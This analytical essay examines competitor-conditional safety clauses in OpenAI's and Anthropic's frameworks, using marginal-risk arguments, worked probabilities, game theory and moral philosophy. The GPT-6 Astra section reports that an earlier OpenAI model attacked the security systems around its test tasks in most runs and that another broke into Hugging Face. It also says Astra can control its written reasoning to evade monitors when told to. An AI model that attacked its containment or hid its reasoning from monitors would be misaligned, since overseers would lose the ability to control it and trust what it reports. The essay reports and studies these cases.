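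Outsiders therefore can't check the most important finding, that gpt-oss stayed below High. They have some reason to want to, because OpenAI had already measured o3 above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it gave a unique signal and that dropping it would leave a major gap. The new TroubleshootingBench gives that decision some support, because o3 fell short of the experts there too. Still, whether these models belonged below High depends heavily on how much weight two troubleshooting tests deserve.

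OpenAI also declined to measure how much an open model could help with requests that a closed one refuses. It expected to learn little, because its closed models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in questions in most of its tests. That is a fair point about the tests, but it means OpenAI did not measure the advantage attackers might get from combining models, which Williams and colleagues think is likely.

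The review was also limited. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether it should release the model. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though METR reports that its conclusions didn't change. METR also pointed out a scenario that OpenAI's assumptions left out. A biology start-up with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain the model for legitimate reasons and publish the result, and a much poorer attacker could then build on the retrained model.

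### How the conclusion has aged

Wallace and colleagues didn't expect their conclusion to last. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and developers would need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment on later open models, so the evidence about those models is indirect.

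The evidence that open models are becoming more capable is strongest for cyberattacks. In August 2025, every model that OpenAI tried scored zero on its simulated networks without help. Within a year, Kimi K3 had taken over AISI's network in one of ten attempts. The networks differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is clear enough. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in February 2026 and was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. An open model that might plausibly count as High therefore appeared about ten months after gpt-oss.

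In biology, the evidence is thinner and doesn't show that an open model has reached OpenAI's threshold.

None of this suggests that releasing gpt-oss was a mistake. Other open models overtook it quickly, so it probably adds little to what attackers can do now. But the question about advancing open models has become a much weaker test. If OpenAI asked it again in late 2026, a model far more capable than gpt-oss could pass because it would be compared with Kimi K3 and its successors, while the question about High would be as hard to pass as it was in 2025.

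### Meta's reasons for Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, more than a year after its previous open model. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics chip, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay of more than 6,000 words with the release.

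Fortune (2026) quotes him as wanting American open models to be the best in the world and asking for the removal of obstacles to their competing. Constellation Research quotes a part of the essay in which he proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He seems to mean that people are safer when many of them have powerful AI than when a few companies do.

OpenAI cited other developers' models to show that gpt-oss would add little, while Zuckerberg treats them as competitors that American models should beat. As a new open model pulls ahead of the others, the marginal-risk argument for releasing it gets weaker and the argument from national leadership gets stronger. If Meta succeeded in publishing the best open model in the world, that model would almost by definition advance what open models can do, which OpenAI had tried to show gpt-oss would not.

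Meta could easily have made the marginal-risk argument for Muse Glimmer, because a 30-billion-parameter model is unlikely to add much for attackers who can already download Kimi K3, which is more than ninety times as large. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the description Meta published with the model, lists training it to refuse harmful requests among the safety measures. People can remove that training, as they can from any open model, but the consequences are probably small with a model this size.

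Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reported in August that Meta had promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a more powerful model, within weeks. SiliconANGLE reported that Meta's board was adopting a structure that would let it define safety criteria for releases. Those criteria matter more than the essay. If they measure only what a model adds to the best open model available at the time, as the threshold in Meta's 2025 framework did, the board could approve increasingly dangerous releases without relaxing its criteria.

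### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, so OpenAI had far more control over who could do what with it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had concluded this the night before.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. It reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 had scored 32%. Because Astra might have seen the ExploitBench flaws in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in the same part of the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert assessments, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser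 and used it to run commands on the underlying computer.

OpenAI's framework hadn't specified any safeguards for this level, so the September announcement in effect did. They address both people who misuse the model and the model acting without authorisation:

- OpenAI gives access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first, and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
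- It trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.
- It monitors the model's reasoning and actions whenever Astra uses tools, and automatically stops work that looks unauthorised.
- After the two-week pause in part of its training, it held its large training run back for longer, until 28 August.

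Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring during training added about 20% to its computing bill. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI hadn't been running it on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what that model could do.

OpenAI tested the model's own behaviour with a trap based on that breach. It gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra launched on 3 September, also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and can sometimes evade the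 monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI released Astra knowing of this weakness because it regards monitoring as a second layer behind good behaviour.

OpenAI did not cite rivals' models in its public reasoning for the decision. Both September posts compare Astra only with Sol, and neither names another company's model. Section 4.2 would have allowed a comparison with rivals' models, and the Safety Advisory Group's deliberations are not public, so such a comparison could still have played some part.

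OpenAI had little to gain from a comparison, so this is weak evidence of restraint. No downloadable model that outsiders had tested came close to Astra's abilities, so attackers blocked by Astra's safeguards had no equally good open substitute. The harder test of restraint will come when an open model catches up. If the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in mid-2026 also applied to Astra, that would happen between January and April 2027, although AISI warned against using its figures to predict whether open models would repeat such jumps.

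Meanwhile, OpenAI has added requirements. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described holding back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet the company's safety standards. It also described training frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI acknowledged that these steps slow its releases.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. As an example, they cited OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, which they said had hurt its competitive position. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*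 (2026), a Greek report on the same proposal, adds that OpenAI made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

Section 4.3 would also have kept OpenAI's safeguards in place under that uncertainty, because it allows a change only after rigorous confirmation. OpenAI went further and added protections while it was unsure about its rivals. The pause followed security incidents involving its own agents, which gave it a reason to act regardless of what other developers were doing. A company that has just taken on extra safety measures also has an obvious interest in rules that impose them on its competitors.

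### Has anyone invoked a clause?

OpenAI promised in April 2025 to publicly acknowledge any adjustment it made because of another developer. Two searches on 4 December 2026 found no such acknowledgement, though two searches are too few to establish that none exists. OpenAI's public actions are consistent with there being none. Once GLM-5.2 became available for download in June 2026, OpenAI could have begun to argue that its trigger for adjusting its cyberattack safeguards had been met, but the changes it announced over the following months all tightened its protections.

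The gpt-oss release is the clearest public case of marginal risk contributing to a release decision, but OpenAI didn't formally relax any safeguards under section 4.3. It had found the model below High capability, so its framework didn't require the safeguards that section would have let it adjust.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite comes closest to a company relaxing its safeguards and citing competitors as the reason. But Anthropic changed the policy itself, and it cited a collective action problem, which is a broader reason than the release of any particular open model.

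Anthropic's policy now requires it to disclose decisions that rest partly on other developers' models, so its Risk Reports are the natural place to look for such reasoning. The December searches didn't cover these reports, Anthropic's system cards, or relaxations by companies other than OpenAI, so it is unknown whether any of them rests on marginal risk. A Risk Report would count as an example only if it showed that Anthropic accepted a risk or left out a protection, and would not have done so if open models didn't exist. Mentioning open models as background wouldn't be enough.

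The most likely kind of relaxation is a company leaving out a safeguard it would otherwise have added, because a comparable open model has appeared. Even a thorough search could miss this, since the company would have no change to announce if its written policy never required the safeguard.

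## Why the least-committed developer decides

A single careless competitor can end a safety commitment at either OpenAI or Anthropic, though the two commitments are structured in opposite ways. Under section 4.3 of its framework, OpenAI keeps its full safeguards unless another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protections only while all the relevant competitors can show that they are careful.

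The safeguards in both policies are most secure when every capable competitor is careful. If nine of OpenAI's ten competitors guard a dangerous model well and the tenth publishes its weights, the tenth is the pivotal developer, meaning that its choice alone decides whether OpenAI may relax its safeguards. This is true even if the tenth has promised nothing and doesn't know about section 4.3.

The developer that has promised the least won't always be the least careful, but a company that never made a public promise doesn't risk the embarrassment of breaking one.

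### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's appendix on competitors describes three situations. Its promises to delay development and deployment apply only to "highly capable" models, but its promise to match a competitor's better protections isn't limited to them. A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, which roughly means that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to the following:

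- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make strong arguments of that kind, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if it can't.
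- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and only one of the competitors is careful. Anthropic isn't in the lead, and it can't show that all its competitors are careful, so neither promise to delay applies. It only has to try to copy the careful competitor's cheaper improvements. If the careless competitor dropped out, Anthropic would have to match the careful one and delay until it could.

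A small open-weight developer that is years behind can't have this effect, because it won't soon have a highly capable model. A developer that is a few months behind might, since Anthropic doesn't define "soon".

The promises to delay may matter sooner than Anthropic first expected. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has met it, though it calls that assessment uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports, however, that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they hadn't.

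Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications". Its promise to delay while it leads covers models that it "will imminently develop", so it could apply before Anthropic has one. But Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that nobody is close behind, or strong evidence that everyone close behind is careful, and it would probably struggle to get either.

The need for evidence makes the matching duty more fragile. Suppose five competitors are close enough to count, each is 80% likely to be careful, and a careful one is 80% likely to be able to prove it. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them are careful is 33%, and the chance that all of them can also prove it is 11%.

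### How often one exception turns up

The same kind of calculation works for OpenAI's trigger, again with made-up numbers. Suppose eight outside developers have made no commitment to withhold or protect dangerous models, and each has a 20% chance in any year of releasing one without comparable safeguards. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them does so is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one meets the trigger is about 83%. With two committed companies at 5% each, the chance is only about 10%.

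The table compares rules for these ten developers. The three-year figures count a developer from its first careless release onward, because it can't take back published weights.

| Who has to be careless before a company may relax | Chance within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 85% | Over 99% |
| Any one of the eight outsiders | 83% | Over 99% |
| At least two of the ten | 53% | 97% |
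| Either of the two committed companies | 10% | 26% |
| A majority (six or more of the ten) | 0.2% | 19% |
| All ten | Practically zero | Under 0.01% |

Better behaviour by most developers makes little difference to a trigger that any one of them can meet. If seven of the eight outsiders halved their chance of a careless release, the chance that at least one of the eight met the trigger would fall only from 83% to 62%. If those seven made no careless releases, the eighth would still meet the trigger in one year out of five, twice as often as the two committed companies together.

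Real developers don't act independently, because they copy each other's methods and often reach the same ability within a few months. In the extreme case where all eight outsiders act together, the chance that at least one is careless falls to 20%, and the chance that a majority are careless rises to 20%. Real developers presumably fall between independence and this extreme, so a majority trigger would fire more often than the table shows.

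OpenAI also has to confirm the trigger, which lowers the odds. If it could confirm only half of the outsiders' careless releases, the yearly figure would drop from 83% to 57%. But open-weight releases are the easiest to confirm because anyone can test them, so the share might well be higher than half.

How much it would help to limit the trigger to signatories depends on which commitment counts. Meta, Mistral and Zhipu all signed the Seoul commitments and publish weights. If Zhipu's GLM-5.3 reached OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, it would meet a trigger limited to Seoul signatories. The 5% figure may also be too low, because signing has so far predicted little about the quality of a developer's safety framework. If the two committed companies were as careless as the outsiders, the chance that at least one of them met the trigger would be 36%. A narrower trigger would have to count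 only developers that have published a framework and promised to withhold dangerous models.

A majority rule has a different weakness, because the number of careless developers is a poor measure of danger. One very capable model that anyone can download may help attackers more than six closed models with mediocre filters. A company could use a majority rule to tell whether carelessness had become normal in the industry, but it would still have to estimate what its own safeguards prevent.

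### What the outsider stands to lose

A company that promises safeguards as long as others have them is using something like tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other player stops. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation because retaliation hurts the player who stopped first. But if OpenAI weakened its cyber filters because another developer had published a dangerous model, the harm would fall on the victims of the extra attacks, and almost none of it on the other developer.

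If OpenAI refused less, an open-weight developer might lose a little business, since some customers choose open models because closed ones refuse too much. On the other hand, a developer that considers safeguards excessive might be pleased to see OpenAI drop some. Either effect probably matters far less than the reasons developers publish weights, such as winning users and building a reputation.

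An outsider also has little reason to think its own restraint would help. With eight outsiders in the example, one that became perfectly careful would cut the yearly chance of a trigger only from 83% to 79%, because any of the other seven could still meet it. Each of the eight can truthfully say that its own restraint would change little, even though restraint by all of them would remove the trigger entirely. A company can likewise argue that its own model adds little to a world full of dangerous ones.

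A developer whose closed service has weak safeguards could add filters later, and OpenAI could then restore its own protections. But an open-weight model remains available even after its developer changes its policy or goes out of business.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. If an open model passes High for cyberattacks, the trigger is met permanently at that threshold. At most six open releases would therefore be needed to meet the trigger at every threshold, and one model could cover several. Section 4.3 doesn't clearly limit the adjustments justified by another developer's High model to safeguards for High models, though OpenAI would have trouble showing that weaker protection for a Critical model added no meaningful risk.

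If open models keep trailing closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI measured for cyber ability, a safeguard on a new ability might be in place for less than a year before an open model offers the same ability without it. That could weaken the case for building expensive safeguards. GovAI notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, emphasised how much effort the company's ASL-3 protections had taken. A company that expects to need a protection for only six months might reasonably choose a cheaper one or spend the money on its next model.

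Anthropic's recent plans give a rough idea of how much less a company will do alone. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to legally require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. Part of the difference may be that this is only a trial, but a company that waits alone also gives its competitors time to catch up.

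Governments once tried a similar clause for battleships. The Second London Naval Treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936, limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the conference that January. Members could exceed the limit if a country outside the treaty built larger ships, provided that they notified and consulted each other. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan about reports that it was building larger ships, and Japan refused to give any assurance. That June they agreed to raise the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact building the Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. The members accepted Japan's refusal to answer as sufficient grounds, a much lower standard than rigorous confirmation, but they set a new fixed limit instead of matching whatever Japan built. They also had a better reason to relax their limit than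 an AI company would have to weaken its safeguards, because a larger battleship helps a navy fight other large battleships, whereas weaker filters don't protect anyone from a competitor's model.

### How small adjustments add up

OpenAI judges separately whether each adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk, and section 4.3 doesn't require it to add up earlier ones. An adjustment that raises the risk by 3% may seem small enough to allow, but ten of them compound to a 34% increase (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34).

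Five companies making two adjustments each would have the same effect as one company making all ten, and each of the five could honestly report that its own contribution was about 6%. None of them would be responsible for checking the total.

A limit measured from a fixed date would catch this. If companies could together add no more than 10% to the risk that existed on, say, 1 January 2026, the first three adjustments would fit (9.3% in total) and the fourth would not (12.6%). But someone would have to track the total across all five companies, and no company's framework assigns that job.

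The floor in section 4.3 doesn't stop the accumulation either, because it is tied to the careless developer's safeguards. Suppose five competitors block 85%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 5% of the people who try to misuse their models, while OpenAI blocks 90%. If the competitor that blocks 5% meets the trigger, OpenAI only has to stay above 5%. A floor set at the median competitor would be 70%. If the four better competitors all improved to 90%, the floor would still be 5%.

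Over several years, the floor can follow the worst release so far instead of the worst current one. A competitor might block 5% of misuse one year and 60% the next, but OpenAI wouldn't have to undo an adjustment it had made in the meantime. Only the clause's risk condition could keep safeguards from gradually weakening to a low level, and only if OpenAI compares each new adjustment with its original safeguards.

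One company's adjustment can also affect the others. Section 4.3 covers any other frontier developer, including one with a framework of its own. If an open release led one careful company to cut its filters, a second with a similar clause could cite both the release and the first company. Policy changes can spread too. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, GovAI worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

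### Weakest links

Economists have studied situations in which the least diligent person decides the outcome for everyone. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island on which each resident owns a slice of the coast and builds a dike along it. When a storm comes, the sea gets in at the lowest dike, so the island's protection is

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

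where each x is the height of one resident's dike. With most public goods that economists study, contributions add up, as they do when people give money to a charity. Hirshleifer also described "best-shot" goods, where only the largest contribution counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile.

Hirshleifer thought that people would neglect a weakest-link good less than an ordinary public good. Residents can't free-ride on their neighbours' dikes, because anyone who builds a low dike gets flooded too. This works best when the residents care about flooding to a similar degree. If one of them cares little about it, that resident builds a low dike, and the neighbours have no reason to build theirs any higher.

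Under a competitor-conditional clause, a company does roughly what those neighbours would do and lowers its protection towards the lowest level around it. That makes sense only if AI misuse is a weakest-link problem, in which every attacker moves to the least protected model and that model is as good as the others. In the worked example about switching, 60% of blocked attackers moved to a somewhat weaker open model, and the company's safeguards kept 57% of their value. Protection against AI misuse is therefore somewhere between a weakest-link good and an ordinary one, and a company that lowers its safeguards to match the least protected model gives up protection that still works.

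A group can end up with a bad outcome even if none of its members is careless. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes an experiment in which groups of 14 to 16 students repeatedly chose a number from 1 to 7. Each student earned more when the group's lowest number was higher, and less when their own number was higher. Everyone would have earned the most if they had all chosen 7. In every large group, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds, whereas most pairs who kept playing together worked their way up to 7. The students all faced the same payoffs, and worrying that someone else would choose low was enough to bring the numbers down. Anthropic's matching duty has the same problem, because doubt about one competitor suspends it even if that competitor is careful.

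The experiment also suggests that small groups can sustain high standards without enforcement. If only two or three developers were close to a threshold, each could watch the others, and a conditional promise might hold. Every new developer that reaches the frontier makes both harder.

### Optimists and racers

A related problem arises even when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider a group whose members can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous scientific result. Each member estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and the estimates vary. If everyone who thinks the action beneficial goes ahead, the most optimistic member decides for the group. The larger the group, the more likely someone is to act when nobody should.

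This explanation applies to developers who publish models because they sincerely believe that openness is safer. It doesn't cover a developer that publishes for commercial reasons and gives the risk little thought, because that decision doesn't come from a mistaken estimate.

It also applies to the companies with conditional clauses, which is perhaps the more useful lesson. Suppose five of them each assess whether a new open model meets their trigger. It doesn't, but each company has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it does. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will make the error and may weaken its safeguards unnecessarily.

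Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of such a group should be more reluctant to act alone and, in many cases, defer to what the group as a whole would decide. For AI companies, that could mean not adjusting until a majority of companies with similar frameworks agreed that the trigger had been met. Such a rule would reduce the chance of a mistaken adjustment in the example from 41% to under 1%. The real improvement would be smaller because the companies would rely on much the same tests by AISI and CAISI, and so tend to make the same mistakes.

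Racing models explain the pressure on careful companies better than they explain the behaviour of outsiders. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity, or how much the team hates losing.

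If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). It prefers to win when s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, capped at 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the limit is 0.2. If the runner-up minds losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the limit is 0.4.

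More teams tend to make this worse because they shrink the leader's margin over the next team. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random from a range, the expected gap between the top two is a third of the range with two teams and a tenth with nine. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

This resembles Anthropic's commitment to delay while it has a significant lead and stop delaying when the lead is gone. In the racing model, the least careful developer isn't always the one that matters. A reckless team far behind the leader has no effect on the leader's safety, while a moderately careful team just behind it has a large one. For AI that automates research, a company should probably worry most about its closest rival. The weakest-link model fits misuse better because it accounts for attackers, whom the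 racing model leaves out. They can use any AI model that is good enough, even if its developer has no chance of leading.

### A permission that companies may not use

Defenders of the clauses can point out that they permit companies to relax safeguards but do not require it. Under Section 4.3, OpenAI "could adjust" its safeguards, but the changes it announced in the months after GLM-5.2 became available made its controls stricter. Anthropic has gone beyond what its appendix requires. According to InfoCom, it postponed the initial training of its next advanced model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause. The appendix also leaves Anthropic free to be more cautious in other circumstances, and the company says there that it would "strongly consider" pausing even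 when none of the three scenarios applies.

Permission to relax a safeguard can still change what a company does. Suppose the safeguard costs the company c and is worth v to it apart from the promise, for example because it helps avoid lawsuits. Suppose also that breaking the promise to keep it would do the company reputational damage worth r. Before the trigger, the company keeps the safeguard if v + r is greater than c. Afterwards, the company can relax the safeguard without breaking its promise, so it keeps the safeguard only if v alone is greater than c. The clause therefore matters only for safeguards that the company was keeping because of its promise, which are the ones the promise was meant to secure.

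Public acknowledgement preserves some of r, because customers and journalists may still criticise an adjustment the framework allows. But a company that can point to a reckless competitor will get less criticism than one that simply breaks its word.

The conditions in section 4.3 are a better reply. An outsider can meet the trigger but can't determine the result of OpenAI's risk assessment. If OpenAI's filters still prevent many attacks after an open release, OpenAI has to keep them at a level where the added risk isn't meaningful. The protection therefore depends on how honestly and carefully OpenAI assesses that risk. GovAI similarly thought Anthropic's old exception gave the company an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. OpenAI's conditions appear to have remained in force, since its *Safety* news page listed no new version of the framework from 7 October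 to 9 November 2026.

Actors outside any safety regime can also be a reason to strengthen protection, since Anthropic recommends higher security as the threat from them grows. But this applies only to protection against theft, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendation unilaterally.

Unlike section 4.3, Anthropic's third scenario gives the most careful competitor some influence. If another company finds a cheap way to block far more misuse, Anthropic has to make a serious effort to match it, even if everyone else is careless. The scenario doesn't cover protections that are much better but much more expensive, such as security against the best state hackers.

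More broadly, Anthropic hopes that careful companies will raise standards by example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes one way it works. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards its safety standard, which he considers woefully inadequate.

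Both may be right about companies that compete with Anthropic for staff and customers, and the practice Amodei describes probably improves those companies' safeguards. But it has much less influence on an open-weight developer in another country that seldom competes with Anthropic for staff, and that developer may well be the pivotal one. The practice can therefore raise the average standard a good deal without raising the lowest.

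According to InfoCom, Amodei argues for binding rules partly on the grounds that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

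## Arguments for and against weakening safeguards

If OpenAI confirmed that anyone could download a model at OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, and its analysts estimated that loosening its own cyber filters would add little risk, Section 4.3 would allow OpenAI to loosen them. OpenAI would still have to decide whether it should.

### The harm will happen anyway

The simplest case for relaxing goes like this:

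1. Attackers whom the company blocks can get the same help from the open model.
2. The company's safeguards therefore prevent almost no harm.
3. A company has no reason to keep paying for a safeguard that prevents almost no harm.
4. So the company may drop it.

Williams and colleagues grant that this seems reasonable at first. The usual reply is that the first premise is rarely true, because not every blocked attacker switches. That is why the safeguards in the earlier worked example kept 57% of their value. But the premise may be nearly true for some attacks. For example, a skilled ransomware gang that targets small, badly defended networks probably has little trouble switching.

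The third premise has a different problem, which is that harms too small to notice can add up to a serious one. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred villagers, each with a hundred beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover held each bandit responsible for a fraction of the total harm, even if nobody could detect that fraction by itself.

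Like the bandits, AI companies that each weaken their safeguards slightly can together cause serious harm. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, and the earlier example of ten 3% adjustments shows how quickly small changes add up.

Glover's bandits each cause a small part of the harm. A company might claim that it causes no harm, because every attacker it helps would have succeeded with the open model. Derek Parfit discussed cases like this in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Neither shooter made the victim worse off, since the other would have killed the victim anyway. Parfit concluded that judging an act only by the difference it makes on its own is a mistake, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together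 harm someone.

Williams and colleagues give a similar example from industry. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without that owner's mine, but it would be strange to conclude that none of the owners did anything wrong.

Parfit also defined the group that did the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Suppose an attacker uses OpenAI's unfiltered model to do something the open model could also have done. Leaving aside the attacker, whose guilt nobody disputes, the smallest such group is OpenAI and the open model's developer. If OpenAI had kept its filters, it would not be in the group.

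This reply is weaker than it looks because Parfit's two shooters fire together, whereas a company that uses section 4.3 acts after the other developer has published weights that nobody can recall. If the company's choice makes no difference to future victims, it is not obvious that the company should spend money to avoid taking part in the harm.

Another of Parfit's examples supports weakening safeguards. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people to rescue them. You could be the fourth, but someone else is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people somewhere else. You should save the ten, even though a quarter share of the larger rescue would be 25 lives. Similarly, a company shouldn't maintain a useless filter if the money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

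I think this is the best version of the argument, but it justifies much less than section 4.3 allows. It works only if the company spends the savings on something that prevents more harm, which section 4.3 doesn't require. The company also has to be confident that the filter is useless, whereas Parfit could stipulate that the other rescuer was there.

When companies first adopt competitor-conditional clauses, nobody has released the dangerous model yet, and several companies are deciding how they will behave if someone does. Their choices can still affect each other, so Parfit's reasoning about groups applies more clearly to adopting these clauses than to using them.

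### The careful company that falls behind

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026 doesn't depend on its safeguards being useless:

1. A company that keeps strict safeguards while its rivals don't will fall behind them.
2. A company that falls behind loses influence over the industry and the ability to do valuable safety research.
3. The world is safer if a careful company stays near the front.
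4. So a careful company shouldn't commit itself to strict safeguards regardless of what its rivals do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that if only careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI points to a longer defence by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. He wanted safety frameworks to push companies to build protections quickly, to test measures that laws could later require, and to create some agreement about the risks. In his view, none of these goals required careful companies to stop while others continued. He also doubts that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer mutual restraint, because he thinks some of Anthropic's rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity.

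Karnofsky argues that there may be a long period when a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. He thinks a company that paused then would look alarmist and might help its competitors raise money. Anthropic calls this period the "zone of ambiguity" and cites biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests but a long laboratory trial gave unclear results. Karnofsky thinks a company might be right to pause alone in some future situation, but he doubts that anyone can define that situation well enough in advance to make a promise about it.

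Non-signatory developers and open-weight releases are good reasons not to promise an indefinite pause, but much weaker reasons to loosen a filter that already works. Anthropic reports that it implemented its ASL-3 protections alone and "at reasonable costs". It was worried about far harder requirements, such as stopping the best-resourced state hackers, which RAND considers impossible at present.

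A company can often estimate how far a particular safeguard would set it back. If its computing power quadruples every year, a 20% overhead like the one Constantin reported for OpenAI's new monitoring sets it back by about seven weeks (ln 1.2 / ln 4 ≈ 0.13 years). That delay matters when open models trail by four to seven months, but it is hardly enough to make a leading company uncompetitive. A one-year pause would be longer than the company's lead over open models.

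The second premise is also less certain than Anthropic has sometimes suggested. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says Anthropic commented after September's White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei wrote in November that his "Race to the Top" still works from behind, only less powerfully. If he is right, a company that slips from first to second loses only some of its influence.

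Any company can believe the third premise about itself. If each of three companies relaxes its safeguards to stay ahead of the other two, believing them less careful, all three can end up with weaker safeguards and roughly the same positions as before.

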